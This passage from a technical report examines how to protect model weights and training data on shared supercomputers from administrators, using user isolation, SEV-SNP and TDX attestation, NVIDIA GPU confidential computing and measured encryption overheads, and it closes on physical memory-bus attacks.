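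On these clusters, users can't see each other's processes or queued jobs, so ordinary users can't see the commands other people run. Once a user's job starts on a compute node, only that user's jobs can run there, and only that user can log in to it. A change to the Linux kernel stops users from making their files accessible to everyone, even by mistake, so they can share files only through approved project groups. The scheduler clears GPU memory after each job.

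The laboratory also wrote a firewall that filters connections by user. When a program opens a network connection, the receiving machine queries the sending machine for the program's owner and accepts the connection only if both ends belong to the same user or an approved group. The firewall checks only new connections, so it doesn't delay data on existing ones. Some direct InfiniBand traffic bypasses the check, and users can still see the names of files in shared temporary directories.

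These measures do not restrict root. Even the firewall relies on the sending machine to report the correct user, and root on that machine can make it report any user.

They can still make it harder to become root or to steal another user's credentials. Hiding users' processes from each other had already protected the laboratory's clusters against a Slurm flaw that came to light in 2020. Separating users in this way would also have been relevant at ByteDance, if the intern there really was an ordinary user who could stop a colleague's programs. It would not have helped if the two shared a project group and he altered code that both could edit.

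Prout and colleagues also give support staff two narrow tools, one for seeing all users' processes and one for publishing shared datasets and models. Staff can then diagnose a slow job or install a model for everyone without full administrator rights, so an intruder has fewer root accounts to steal.

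## Encrypted memory and attestation for scientific computing

The systems at Göttingen, SURF and LUMI all have two weaknesses that an administrator could exploit. An administrator with root access to the compute node can read a job's memory, and the server that releases the keys can't reliably check what software the node is running. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that addresses both problems. It encrypts and isolates part of the memory so that the host's administrator can't read it, and it provides attestation, a signed statement about the software it started. Confidential computing means running programs this way and releasing their keys only after attestation.

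Intel's SGX protects all or part of a program in a region of memory called an enclave. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so most software runs unchanged. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain AMD's design in detail in *AMD SEV-SNP*. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but they are frank about the design's limits.

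### How SEV-SNP shuts out the host's root

SEV-SNP protects virtual machines from root on the host, which SURF's setup did not do. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip as the CPU cores, creates a random encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller. All data moving to and from the memory chips pass through this controller, which encrypts them when they are written and decrypts them when they are read.

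Root on the host controls the chip's main cores, but no software on those cores can read the key, so any copy root makes of the virtual machine's memory is unreadable. The processor also encrypts its registers whenever the virtual machine pauses, which the original SEV did not do.

Encryption alone does not stop tampering. Recent AMD chips encrypt memory with AES-XTS, which is as open to rollback there as it is in LUKS volumes. The host also maps each address in the virtual machine to a physical page of memory, so root could swap one page for another without decrypting anything.

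SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that uses about 0.4% of memory, with a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page, the address where the page should appear, and whether the virtual machine has accepted it. The processor checks the entry whenever the virtual machine uses its private memory or the host tries to write to it.

Suppose Alice's virtual machine has stored part of its weights at address A, and root wants the virtual machine to read older weights instead. Root can't overwrite the page, because the table lists it as hers. Root can assign a different page to address A, but doing so always clears the "accepted" mark, and only the virtual machine can set it again. At the next read, the processor finds an unaccepted page and raises an error. The virtual machine has already accepted a page at that address, so the host must have switched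 the page, and the virtual machine should stop.

Root can still watch which pages the virtual machine uses and when. On older chips, root can also look for repeats in the encrypted memory, since the same value at the same address always encrypts to the same result. Researchers have inferred data this way. Current chips can hide the encrypted memory from the host, and Alice can refuse to start the job without that feature. Most neural network training should reveal less through its access patterns than a database search does, because multiplying two matrices touches the same addresses whatever numbers the matrices hold.

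The protection ends where data leave the virtual machine's memory. Files still need disk encryption, and messages to other nodes need network encryption. Devices normally can't reach the private memory, so the virtual machine has to copy data through an unprotected buffer. Newer hardware can let a device access that memory once it has proved its identity, which matters for network cards and GPUs. Root can still stop the virtual machine at any time.

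### Measuring the starting software

While the virtual machine is being assembled, the Secure Processor computes a fingerprint of everything loaded into it. For each page $i$ it updates the fingerprint $d$ as

$$d_i = \mathrm{SHA384}(d_{i-1},\ \mathrm{SHA384}(p_i),\ a_i,\ t_i,\ v_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the page's contents, $a_i$ its address, $t_i$ its type and $v_i$ its access permissions. Changing one byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, gives a different final value, called the measurement. The contents of a few special pages, such as the one that holds the virtual machine's secret keys, stay out of the calculation so that the result is the same every time.

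The measurement can cover the firmware, the Linux kernel, the kernel's settings and the small file system it starts from. It does not cover programs that the virtual machine loads from disk later. Alice can protect those programs with dm-verity if she includes the system disk's root hash in the measured files.

The virtual machine can then request a report, which contains the measurement, the firmware versions, an identifier for the chip and 64 bytes supplied by the virtual machine. The Secure Processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets fused into that chip during manufacture. AMD publishes certificates that link this key to its root key.

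TDX works in much the same way but also has four registers for recording later stages, such as the kernel and its settings, as they load. An SGX enclave signs TDX's reports (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*), so TDX still depends on the older technology.

### Releasing a key after attestation

Attestation reports let a key server give Alice's job its keys at three in the morning without a secret token in the batch script.

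1. Alice builds the image for her virtual machine and calculates the measurement it should produce. She gives the key server this value and the key to her LUKS volume.

2. Slurm starts the job, and the host launches the virtual machine. Inside its encrypted memory, the virtual machine creates a new key pair and contacts the key server.

3. The server sends a challenge, a random number $n$ that it has not used before.

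4. The virtual machine computes $r = H(n, pk)$, a hash of the challenge and its public key $pk$, and requests a report containing $r$. The request is encrypted with a key shared only with the Secure Processor, so the host can't alter it.

5. The server checks the signature and the certificates behind it, using its own copy of AMD's root certificate. It compares the measurement with Alice's value and recomputes $r$. It also rejects outdated firmware and any virtual machine started in debugging mode.

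6. If everything matches, the server encrypts the LUKS key with $pk$ and sends it. Only this virtual machine has the private key needed to open it.

The challenge stops an attacker from reusing an old report. The public key is included because root on the host carries all the traffic and could otherwise forward a genuine report with a different public key and receive the LUKS key.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that releases disk keys in this way, bound to one virtual machine, and repeats attestation about every 72 minutes. A repeated check can show that the machine is still running in protected mode, but a measurement of the starting software can't reveal a break-in after startup.

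#### What this changes at the image server

An attested image, unlike GWDG's system image, does not need to contain a private key, so administrators can be allowed to read it. If an administrator adds a program to the image, its measurement changes and the key server does not release the keys. The same check withholds the keys from a node that receives an altered image over the boot network or is restarted from an administrator's own image. HPCS could have used this check on LUMI in place of the dummy endpoint.

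The measurement has to cover Alice's program as well as the operating system. If her image accepted any script, an attacker could start a genuine copy of it, let it fetch her keys and submit a script that copies out the data. GWDG's signature check would still be useful, provided it ran inside the virtual machine and Alice's public key were part of the measured image.

Someone still has to decide which measurement is correct. If the centre's staff build the image and publish the expected value, an administrator can add a backdoor and publish the value for the altered image. Attestation would then correctly confirm that the node was running the backdoored image. Alice can avoid this by building the image herself, or by rebuilding the centre's image from public source code and comparing the results. The comparison works only if the build produces exactly the same bytes each time, and a single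 timestamp in a file can prevent that.

The key server remains a target, as GWDG's Vault was, and an administrator with root access to it could now also change the expected value. Alice could run the server at her own institution, or the centre could run it inside a TEE and let her attest it first.

SEV-SNP would not stop an attacker who exploits flaws in her own software through its ordinary network connections. She also has to trust AMD's hardware, firmware and handling of its root keys. Asad and colleagues report that researchers chained several firmware flaws to extract the secret behind the signing keys of AMD's first SEV-SNP generation, using software alone. They could then forge reports for an affected chip, including reports that claimed newer firmware. A key server is less exposed to this if it accepts only the identifiers of the centre's own chips, because it will reject reports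 forged with a secret taken from a chip elsewhere. The design also assumes that whoever houses the machine will not physically attack the hardware, which is a large assumption when technicians have access to it.

### The cost on a single machine

In *Performance Analysis of Scientific Computing Workloads on Trusted Execution Environments*, Akram, Giannakou and colleagues (2020) measured the performance of scientific programs under SGX and the original SEV. Like Nolte and colleagues, they assumed that a cluster's administrators could not be trusted.

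The AMD tests used three servers, two with 24 cores and one with 128. The SGX tests used a six-core Intel desktop because no server processor with SGX was available at the time. The programs included the NAS benchmarks, which are a standard set of scientific calculations; searches on a map of US roads; simulations of traffic, fluids and particles; BLASTN, a genetic search program; and LightGBM, which trains decision trees and represented machine learning.

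| Configuration | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| SGX | 1.2 to 126 times |
| SEV with default memory placement | 1 to 3.4 times |
| SEV with memory spread evenly | 1 to 1.15 times |
| Road-map searches in a virtual machine | 1 to 4 times |

SGX was slow mainly because it had only about 100 MB of protected memory. Programs that needed more had to move pages in and out, with encryption each time. One benchmark that needed just 28 MB ran at nearly normal speed. The 126-fold slowdown occurred in a shortest-route search because the program printed progress messages, and its threads had to leave the enclave to coordinate the printing. With a single thread, the slowdown was 20-fold.

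Those figures are a poor guide to SGX today because newer server processors allow far more protected memory. A 2025 test used 32 GiB. But adapting programs is still a problem. Akram and colleagues used SCONE, a tool for running existing software with SGX, and could not compile BLASTN for it.

SEV's worst slowdowns came from Linux's default memory placement. In a large server, each group of cores has some memory close by and reaches the rest more slowly. SEV's encryption depends on a page's physical address, so the host can't move a page after the virtual machine has started. The host therefore reserves all the memory at launch, and Linux took it from the memory near one group of cores. Most cores then had to fetch their data from more distant memory. Akram and colleagues removed most of the slowdown by spreading the memory evenly with `numactl`, a standard Linux command. They expected the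 problem to persist in SEV-SNP.

The 1.15 figure can't include every program, because some ran much more slowly in any virtual machine, encrypted or not. The shortest-route search took four times as long with 128 threads, though only 1.7 times as long with 32. BLASTN, searching a 245 GB database, was slow on a server with 64 GB of memory because it kept reading from a virtual disk. On a server with 1 TB of memory, it had no noticeable slowdown.

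Starting an ordinary virtual machine took about a minute, and SEV increased this by up to 47% for a machine with 48 GB of memory. Akram and colleagues left startup time out of their slowdown figures. The extra delay would matter for short jobs but not for a training run of several weeks.

These tests are encouraging for encrypted memory on a processor, but they provide very little evidence about training a large model. LightGBM does not train neural networks, no test used a GPU, and the original SEV lacked the page-ownership checks. Keke Chen (2022) adds in *Confidential High-Performance Computing in the Public Cloud* that the figures do not account for protection against attackers who watch access patterns. Hiding which blocks a program reads can require many extra reads for each real one, and that number grows with the logarithm of the file's size.

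### Several nodes

Akram and colleagues also connected virtual machines on different nodes. Turning SEV on halved the bandwidth between them, even without network encryption. Encrypting the traffic with OpenVPN, a common program for private networks, cut bandwidth by more than a factor of ten and increased delays almost twentyfold. They concluded that TEEs on several nodes needed a faster design.

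*MPI-SGX* (Shimojima, Yamaki and colleagues, 2025), a poster at the SC25 supercomputing conference, proposes a message-passing library for SGX that encrypts each message and attaches an authentication code. One process creates a random key and sends it to every other process, encrypted with that process's public key, so the key never crosses the interconnect in clear text, unlike in Secure HPC. The library attests all nodes at the start and at intervals during the job, and aborts the whole job if any node fails attestation.

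In a test that bounced messages between two processes, the protected version had 6.6 times the delay of ordinary message passing and up to 49% less bandwidth. Bandwidth fell most with 2 MB messages, a concern for training, which sends a lot of data in large messages. In LULESH, a fluid simulation, the slowdown shrank as the problem size grew. The test network was 10-gigabit Ethernet, so the same encryption might slow a faster interconnect, such as one with 400-gigabit ports, much more.

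The design also puts the key management system on the login node, and the poster does not mention an enclave for it. Without one, an attacker with root on the login node, probably the most exposed machine in the cluster, could take the keys without having to break the enclaves elsewhere.

More recently, Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Enforcing Attestable Workflows across Untrusted Networks*, report much lower overhead. In their system, nodes attest each other and exchange keys inside TEEs. A small program in each virtual machine's kernel, which is included in the attestation measurement, then handles the encrypted traffic. Distributed jobs took 6.1% longer than without encryption, compared with 62% longer for systems that handle this traffic outside the kernel. A cluster of 100 nodes was ready in under 1.5 seconds.

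The 6.1% figure is promising for scientific workflows but hard to apply to training. The system spends 6 microseconds on each packet. If all of that is processor time, one core can handle about 0.7 GB a second with 4-kilobyte packets, and a 400-gigabit port at full speed would need more than 70 cores. The system also runs in the kernel, so it can't process traffic that bypasses the kernel, as InfiniBand's direct memory access normally does.

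Attestation should scale well enough. If every node in a 1,000-node job checked every other node, there would be 999,000 checks. *Careful Whisper* (2025) proposes that nodes pass on the results of checks they have already made, so that under ideal conditions traffic grows linearly with the number of nodes. A job with a central key server gets the same linear growth more simply, because each node attests once to the server.

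Ayaz Akram became more sceptical of commercial TEEs after the 2020 study, which had concluded that SEV suited most workloads if sites configured it correctly. His dissertation, *Hardware/Software Co-Design for Secure High Performance Computing Systems* (Akram, 2023), concludes that commercial TEEs do not fit HPC because some are too slow, some require too many changes to programs, and some leave out parts of the machine that HPC programs use. Both conclusions are defensible, since the 2020 study covered single machines without accelerators and the dissertation covered the whole system. Akram's alternative, which he tested in simulation, protects a program's data while leaving an untrusted operating system to manage the machine.

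Supercomputing centres were still debating confidential computing in June 2026. The programme entry for *Confidential Supercomputing* (2026), a panel at the ISC supercomputing conference, lists the questions of whether it is an achievable next step or mainly a way to look compliant, and whether confidentiality conflicts with the design principles that make supercomputers fast.

### When the cloud provider supplies the evidence

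Cloud companies already rent out machines with SEV-SNP and TDX and advertise them as protection from their own staff. Chen describes TEEs as moving trust from the cloud provider to the processor's maker. Eisoldt and colleagues examined how attestation worked at Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud in early 2025, and found that customers still had to trust the provider in all five services studied.

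| Service | What the customer can check | Why the provider is still trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Azure virtual machine, SEV-SNP | A report made at startup and stored by Microsoft's software | Closed Microsoft software sits between the customer's system and the processor |
| Azure containers, SEV-SNP | A new report that includes a fingerprint of the customer's rules for the containers | A closed Microsoft system enforces those rules |
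| AWS virtual machine, SEV-SNP | A new report on open-source firmware | The report does not cover the operating system, which AWS's tools modify before launch |
| Google virtual machine, SEV-SNP | A new report on the firmware | The firmware is closed, and the report does not cover the operating system |
| Google virtual machine, TDX | A new report on the firmware and operating system | Closed Google firmware records the operating system's measurements |

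Azure's ordinary virtual machines differ most from the procedure for Alice's key. The customer can't put a new challenge into the processor's report, because Microsoft's software requests the report once and keeps it. Microsoft also offers a service that checks reports for customers. The service runs in an SGX enclave and can be attested, but its code is closed, so customers can only compare its measurement with a value that Microsoft supplies. Customers can check reports independently instead, but they still can't inspect the closed software in the virtual machine.

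Anyone can rebuild AWS's firmware from source and reproduce its measurement, but two virtual machines with the same firmware and different operating systems produce the same measurement. A customer who releases a key based on that measurement can't tell whether the operating system is the one they chose or a tampered copy.

Eisoldt and colleagues suggest several reasons for these choices. Governments can compel providers to hand over data, providers may need to maintain the firmware themselves, and many customers worry more about their business partners than about the cloud provider. The last reason does not apply to everyone. Gematik, which sets requirements for digital health services in Germany, demands that operators of electronic patient records be technically unable to access the keys.

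These services protect against an intruder or administrator with root on one host, who can't read the virtual machine's memory and may have no way to change the firmware that the company distributes. They offer much less protection against the people who build and approve that firmware, or against a company acting under a government order. The survey goes too far when it calls the services, strictly speaking, superfluous, because it treats the provider as a single attacker rather than as many employees with different rights.

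A research centre has no commercial reason to keep its firmware closed, so it could avoid much of this problem by publishing the source code for everything in the measurement, or by letting each group supply its own image and expected value. Its staff would then find it harder to diagnose a failing job, as GWDG's staff already do on nodes they can't monitor.

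## Training on NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing

During training, a model's weights are on GPUs, so encrypting the processor's memory is not enough while root controls the GPU's driver. In NVIDIA's solution, the driver runs inside Alice's encrypted virtual machine, and the GPU blocks access from anywhere else. NVIDIA introduced this with its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and kept it in Blackwell (the B200 and B300). In January 2026 it announced Vera Rubin, which it says will protect a whole rack of GPUs.

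*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) requires the virtual machine's processor to support TDX if it is made by Intel, or SEV if it is made by AMD. It recommends SEV-SNP but does not require it, although the original SEV lacks SEV-SNP's page-ownership checks.

Many research machines can't meet these requirements. NVIDIA's comparison of its processors lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for its successor, Vera. Isambard-AI and Alps both pair Grace processors with Hopper GPUs, so the Apertus team could not have used this protection. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) points out that older GPUs such as the A100 lack it too, and this rules out part of KISSKI's secure partition.

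### A training step through one machine

Each training step starts with a batch of examples in the virtual machine's memory. On Hopper and Blackwell systems, the Intel or AMD processor encrypts this memory, and root on the host can't read it. In Vera Rubin, the Vera processor is meant to do the same.

The batch then crosses PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU. The driver encrypts it with AES-GCM and places it in a bounce buffer, the unprotected memory through which the virtual machine exchanges data with devices. The GPU copies the encrypted batch and decrypts it internally. Root can read the buffer and a technician can tap the connection, but both get only encrypted data and can't change it without being detected.

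Two newer standards, TDISP and IDE, would let the GPU read the private memory directly over an encrypted connection if the processor, the GPU and any switch between them all support this. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested an eight-GPU Blackwell server that still used bounce buffers. Data moved at about 10 GB/s per GPU because a single processor core does the encryption for each GPU, and adding threads didn't help. They also report a speed of only 3.5 GB/s into the GPU, compared with 51.6 GB/s without protection, but don't explain why it is lower than the 10 GB/s figure.

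Even the lower speed is more than enough for training on text, which needs less than a megabyte a second. Checkpoints are larger, but if eight GPUs each send an eighth of a 980 GB checkpoint at 10 GB/s, the transfer takes about 12 seconds. The driver also encrypts the commands that start each calculation on the GPU. Sending one took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, and this delay accumulates in programs that issue many small commands.

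The GPU computes on unencrypted data. On Hopper, its main memory is unencrypted too, according to Chrapek and colleagues. Hardware firewalls block requests from the host and other GPUs, so root can't read the weights there. The memory chips are inside the same package as the GPU, which makes them much harder to tap than ordinary memory modules.

It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts its GPU memory. Chrapek and colleagues expected that it would, and Asad and Grunseid describe weights as encrypted there. But their list of what the system encrypts includes only PCIe transfers, commands and traffic between GPUs, and they measured no slowdown in GPU memory. A cautious user should assume that Blackwell relies on access controls, as Hopper does. VentureBeat reports that Vera Rubin encrypts "every bus", meaning the connections between chips, but this does not establish whether its GPU memory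 is encrypted.

### NVLink and the size of a protected group

GPUs in the same machine exchange weights and gradients over NVLink, NVIDIA's own fast connection. This is where the three generations differ most.

A Hopper GPU can run alone in a protected virtual machine, with NVLink disabled. For larger jobs, NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to one virtual machine. NVIDIA supports no other arrangement in this mode, and programs must use NCCL, its library for communication between GPUs. Traffic over PCIe stays encrypted, but NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance.

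Root on the host has no GPU of its own on that network to listen from, but a reply in an NVIDIA developer forum thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attack could expose the traffic. The reply adds that equipment for decoding NVLink is probably hard to obtain because the technology is proprietary. That may deter a technician more than a well-funded thief.

Blackwell has dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink traffic, but the software came later than the chips. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user found that NVLink disappeared in a protected virtual machine with eight GPUs, but later confirmed that it worked with version 590 of the driver. NVIDIA says a protected group can include up to eight GPUs on its HGX B200 and B300 boards. Blackwell also comes in racks of 72 GPUs, but those use Grace processors,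 so they can't protect the host's memory.

An NVIDIA executive quoted in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* calls the system the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment". The rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises speeds across the rack close to those of unencrypted systems. The trade press repeats NVIDIA's claims without testing them.

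The rack is also unlikely to run as a single protected virtual machine, the way an eight-GPU server can. It has 18 trays, each with two processors and four GPUs. If each tray runs its own operating system, a job that uses the whole rack needs at least 18 virtual machines, and each must verify the others before it shares any weights.

| Where the data are | Hopper | Blackwell (HGX B200 and B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72, as announced |
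|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory | Encrypted by the Intel or AMD processor | Encrypted by the Intel or AMD processor | Encrypted by the Vera processor |
| Between processor and GPU | Encrypted by the driver and the GPU | Encrypted by the driver and the GPU | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Unencrypted, with outside access blocked | Outside access blocked; encryption unclear | Protected; encryption unclear |
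| Between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted by the GPUs | Encrypted |
| Between machines or racks | Up to the job | Up to the job | Outside the rack-scale claim |
| GPUs in one protected group | 1, or exactly 8 | Up to 8 | 72 |

### Traffic beyond the group

A job on 1,000 B200s needs at least 125 protected virtual machines, and NVIDIA's protection does not cover the traffic between them. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a reference design for running protected workloads, leaves it to programs to set up their own secure connections.

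Outgoing data pass through an unprotected buffer on their way to the network card. If the training program doesn't encrypt them first, root on the host can read them there without tapping a network cable. This gap is easy to overlook, and it could undo the rest of the protection. In sharded training, root could collect the complete working weights during a single step. GWDG's network partitions would keep other nodes out but would not stop the host's own administrator.

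Confidential mode also slows data transfer between GPUs in different machines. Normally, a network card can read a GPU's memory directly, a feature called GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so data must travel from the GPU to the processor, across the network to another processor, and then to the other GPU. They did not measure the slowdown. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB/s for protected H100 machines in the cloud, compared with 40 GB/s normally. At those speeds, receiving the 140 GB of working weights of a 70-billion-weight model would take about 47 seconds instead of 3.5, and a training step may need them more than once.

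IPsec, a common method of encrypting network traffic, can add up to 90% overhead, according to Chrapek and colleagues. A Blackwell server could probably exceed 3 GB/s because each of its eight GPUs has a separate encrypted channel to the processor, but the processor would still have to encrypt all the data again before sending it over the network. TDISP could eventually let a GPU and a network card exchange data directly within the protected system, if both devices and the processor support it.

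### Checking the GPUs

The host's administrator decides whether a GPU starts in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid switched it on by setting a bit in each GPU before starting the virtual machine. A malicious administrator could leave it off, so Alice's key server needs evidence from the GPUs as well as the processor.

GPU attestation works much like processor attestation. Each GPU uses a key built into the chip to sign a report on its identity and firmware, and NVIDIA's online attestation service compares the report with the expected values. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, attestation also covers the switches. Alice should release her keys only if every device passes.

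She therefore depends on NVIDIA for the hardware and firmware, and for the verdict if she uses its service. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an independent security study, calls NVIDIA's system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct its design before they could test whether data stayed protected between processor and GPU, and reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

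Confidential mode also disables detailed performance tracing on the GPU and restricts its timers, because both could leak information about the workload. Engineers would therefore have fewer tools for finding the cause of unexplained failures, as ByteDance's engineers spent months trying to do.

### What encryption costs in training

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured training in which every GPU has a full copy of the model and the GPUs exchange only gradients. It tested two image models (ResNet-50 and ResNet-101) and two sizes each of the language models BERT and GPT-2.

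With two GPUs, encryption made a training step between 2 and 17 times as long. With four, steps took 8.68 times as long on average, and those of GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights, took 41.6 times as long. With eight, the average rose to 16 times and GPT-2 XL reached 81.8 times, with encryption and authentication taking up 98.8% of each GPT-2 XL step.

The cause is ring all-reduce, the method GPUs use to add up their gradients. Suppose four GPUs form a ring. Each divides its gradients into four pieces and sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes on the sum. After three rounds, each GPU has the total for one piece. Three more rounds distribute the totals to all four GPUs.

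In all six rounds, every GPU has to encrypt and authenticate what it sends, and decrypt and check what it receives. It can't add its numbers to an encrypted piece. When it only forwards a finished total, it still has to decrypt the piece and encrypt it again for the next GPU. With $n$ GPUs and $k$ exchanges per training step, each GPU therefore performs

$$N = 4k(n-1)$$

of these operations.

PyTorch, the software that Lee and colleagues used for training, is designed to make $k$ large. It collects gradients in "buckets" and sends each bucket as soon as it is full, while the GPU is still calculating the rest. This works well without encryption, when communication takes at most 2.6% of a GPT-2 XL step. ResNet-50 needs 5 exchanges per step and GPT-2 XL needs 142, so with four GPUs, $N$ is 60 for ResNet-50 and 1,704 for GPT-2 XL.

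Small exchanges are inefficient because much of the overhead of encrypting and checking an exchange hardly depends on its size. Lee and colleagues showed this by enlarging the buckets for GPT-2 XL. The last column is the number of exchanges multiplied by the overhead of each.

| Size of each exchange | Exchanges per step | Relative cost of each | Relative total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 MB | 145 | 1 | 145 |
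| 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 53 |
| 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 32 |
| 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14 |
| 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 22 |

An exchange of 123 MB takes only 8% longer than one of 44 MB, so sending fewer, larger exchanges saves a lot of time. Above 430 MB, the GPU can no longer check all the authentication codes in parallel, and the total time rises again. The row for 430 MB looks wrong, because nine exchanges of that size would carry about 3.9 GB, while the other rows carry at least 6 GB. The measured times still improved greatly at that setting. Training took 1.62 times as long as normal on two GPUs and 3.03 times as long on four.

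The overhead was even lower with sharded training, where GPT-2 XL on two GPUs took 21% longer than without encryption. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the smaller amount of data in each exchange. The number of exchanges may be a better explanation, because sharded training needed five per step instead of 142.

Lee and colleagues measured these slowdowns in an emulation because NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for encrypted training on several GPUs. They wrote their own encryption programs, which ran on the GPUs' general-purpose cores. The emulated times for BERT and GPT-2 on a single GPU differed by an average of only 1.3% from the times on a real H100 in confidential mode. But a single GPU exchanges no gradients, so the comparison did not test the encryption of gradient exchanges, which caused nearly all of the slowdown. GPT-2 XL is also an extreme case because memory limits allowed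 only one example per GPU in each step, which left each GPU very little computation to do between exchanges.

Asad and Grunseid later measured training on real hardware with encrypted NVLink. They work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in reporting low overhead, but they describe their method in detail. Each pair of runs used the same server, disks and eight B200 GPUs, and differed only in whether confidential mode and the protected virtual machine were on. One of their models was a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its weights for each token.

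| Model | Normal step | Protected step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| About 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

They attribute the whole increase to encrypted traffic between GPUs, because the calculations ran at normal speed. Encryption reduced the speed of all-reduce from 185 to 156 GB/s, a loss of 16%, although the loss is listed as 10% in their table. Encryption still slows small transfers the most on Blackwell, where a short write from one GPU to another took about four times as long as normal.

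Their explanation for the 8-bit result is unconvincing. They argue that 8-bit numbers shorten the calculations, so communication takes up a larger share of the step, but the normal 8-bit step was slightly longer than the 16-bit one. Their advice to use 16-bit numbers for protected training is still sound, since the 8-bit run was slower in both modes.

For a job that fits on eight GPUs, 10–25% is a much better estimate than the 16-fold average from the emulation, because Blackwell encrypts traffic in hardware and the larger models did far more computation between exchanges. Neither study measured training across several machines, which is how developers train large models and where losing GPUDirect RDMA would matter most.

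### Why running a model costs less

Most published tests of confidential GPUs concern inference, which means running a finished model. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented one H100 from Google Cloud and measured how many tokens it produced per second with and without confidential computing. They report drops of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they calculated these as shares of the speed with confidential computing on. As shares of the speed with it off, the drops are 15.0% and 17.5%. Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of 4–8% on the same type of GPU with other models and software.

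On Blackwell, Asad and Grunseid found losses of 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard versions. Most of that gap arises because confidential mode makes the GPU wait while the program reads back each new token. Normally, the GPU works on the next token during this read. Moving the read to a separate thread almost eliminated the loss on a single GPU.

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal speed with confidential computing enabled. Its own results for a 397-billion-parameter model on the B300 show speed losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number and length of requests.

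None of this shows how much overhead confidential computing adds to training. During inference, a model's weights are fixed and stay on the GPU after loading. If the model fits on one GPU, nothing needs to cross NVLink. Training changes every weight at every step, and the GPUs have to combine their results each time.

One inference test comes closer to training. Before a model answers, it processes the whole prompt at once, and the GPUs exchange a lot of data. It then produces the answer token by token, with small exchanges that hardly slow it down. When Asad and Grunseid limited answers to 256 tokens, encryption reduced throughput on eight GPUs by 14.4%, compared with 1.1% for answers of 2,048 tokens. Training on a fixed dataset resembles the prompt stage because the GPUs process long texts all at once, with no token-by-token stage to reduce the average slowdown. This probably explains why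 14.4% is close to the 13% they measured in training.

### Releasing weights only to attested machines

A team that adapts an existing model, or resumes from a checkpoint, has to get the weights onto the cluster without exposing them to its administrators. The team can encrypt the weights and have a key server release the key after attestation, as with Alice's dataset. NVIDIA's reference design does this for containers by running each group of them in a small protected virtual machine, which downloads the encrypted model and requests the key from an outside server.

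In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers who send their models to customers' machines. The developer signs a list of conditions under which a machine may decrypt the weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes an exchange much like the one that releases Alice's LUKS key, except that the developer can also require an attestation report from the GPU.

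The developer can withdraw permission later. This can prevent the next release, but it can't by itself erase weights that a machine has already decrypted.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. The public demonstration proves much less, because it runs the key server and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation reports and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the accompanying test suite use artificial certificates, and the suite skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs. If the tests pass, the code follows the standard's logic, but a developer still has to find out whether the code would reject a real machine when it should.

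The standard is designed for finished models, and training adds two complications. Every virtual machine in a large job needs the key, so a single one that wrongly passes attestation could expose the weights. Training also produces new weights, so the job has to encrypt each checkpoint before it leaves the virtual machine and arrange for a later job to get the key. The approved program must do this correctly, because a program that saves its checkpoints unencrypted can also pass attestation.

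The standard also fails if an attacker has extracted a chip's signing key and can forge reports. OPAQUE does not claim to solve this problem and refers developers to research in which people with physical access to the hardware broke confidential computing.

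## Physical attacks on encrypted memory

Intel and AMD designed their memory encryption to resist an attacker who controls a server's software but can't open its case. Data-centre staff have physical access to the servers, and since 2024 researchers have published five attacks that exploit such access. Four of them use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and carries the traffic between the module and the processor.

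Equipment for monitoring traffic on the memory bus used to be expensive. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues monitored this traffic to work out which addresses a protected program was using. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues estimated that the 2020 setup cost around $170,000, and built their own for under $1,000 with parts from second-hand marketplaces.

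### What the encryption leaves out

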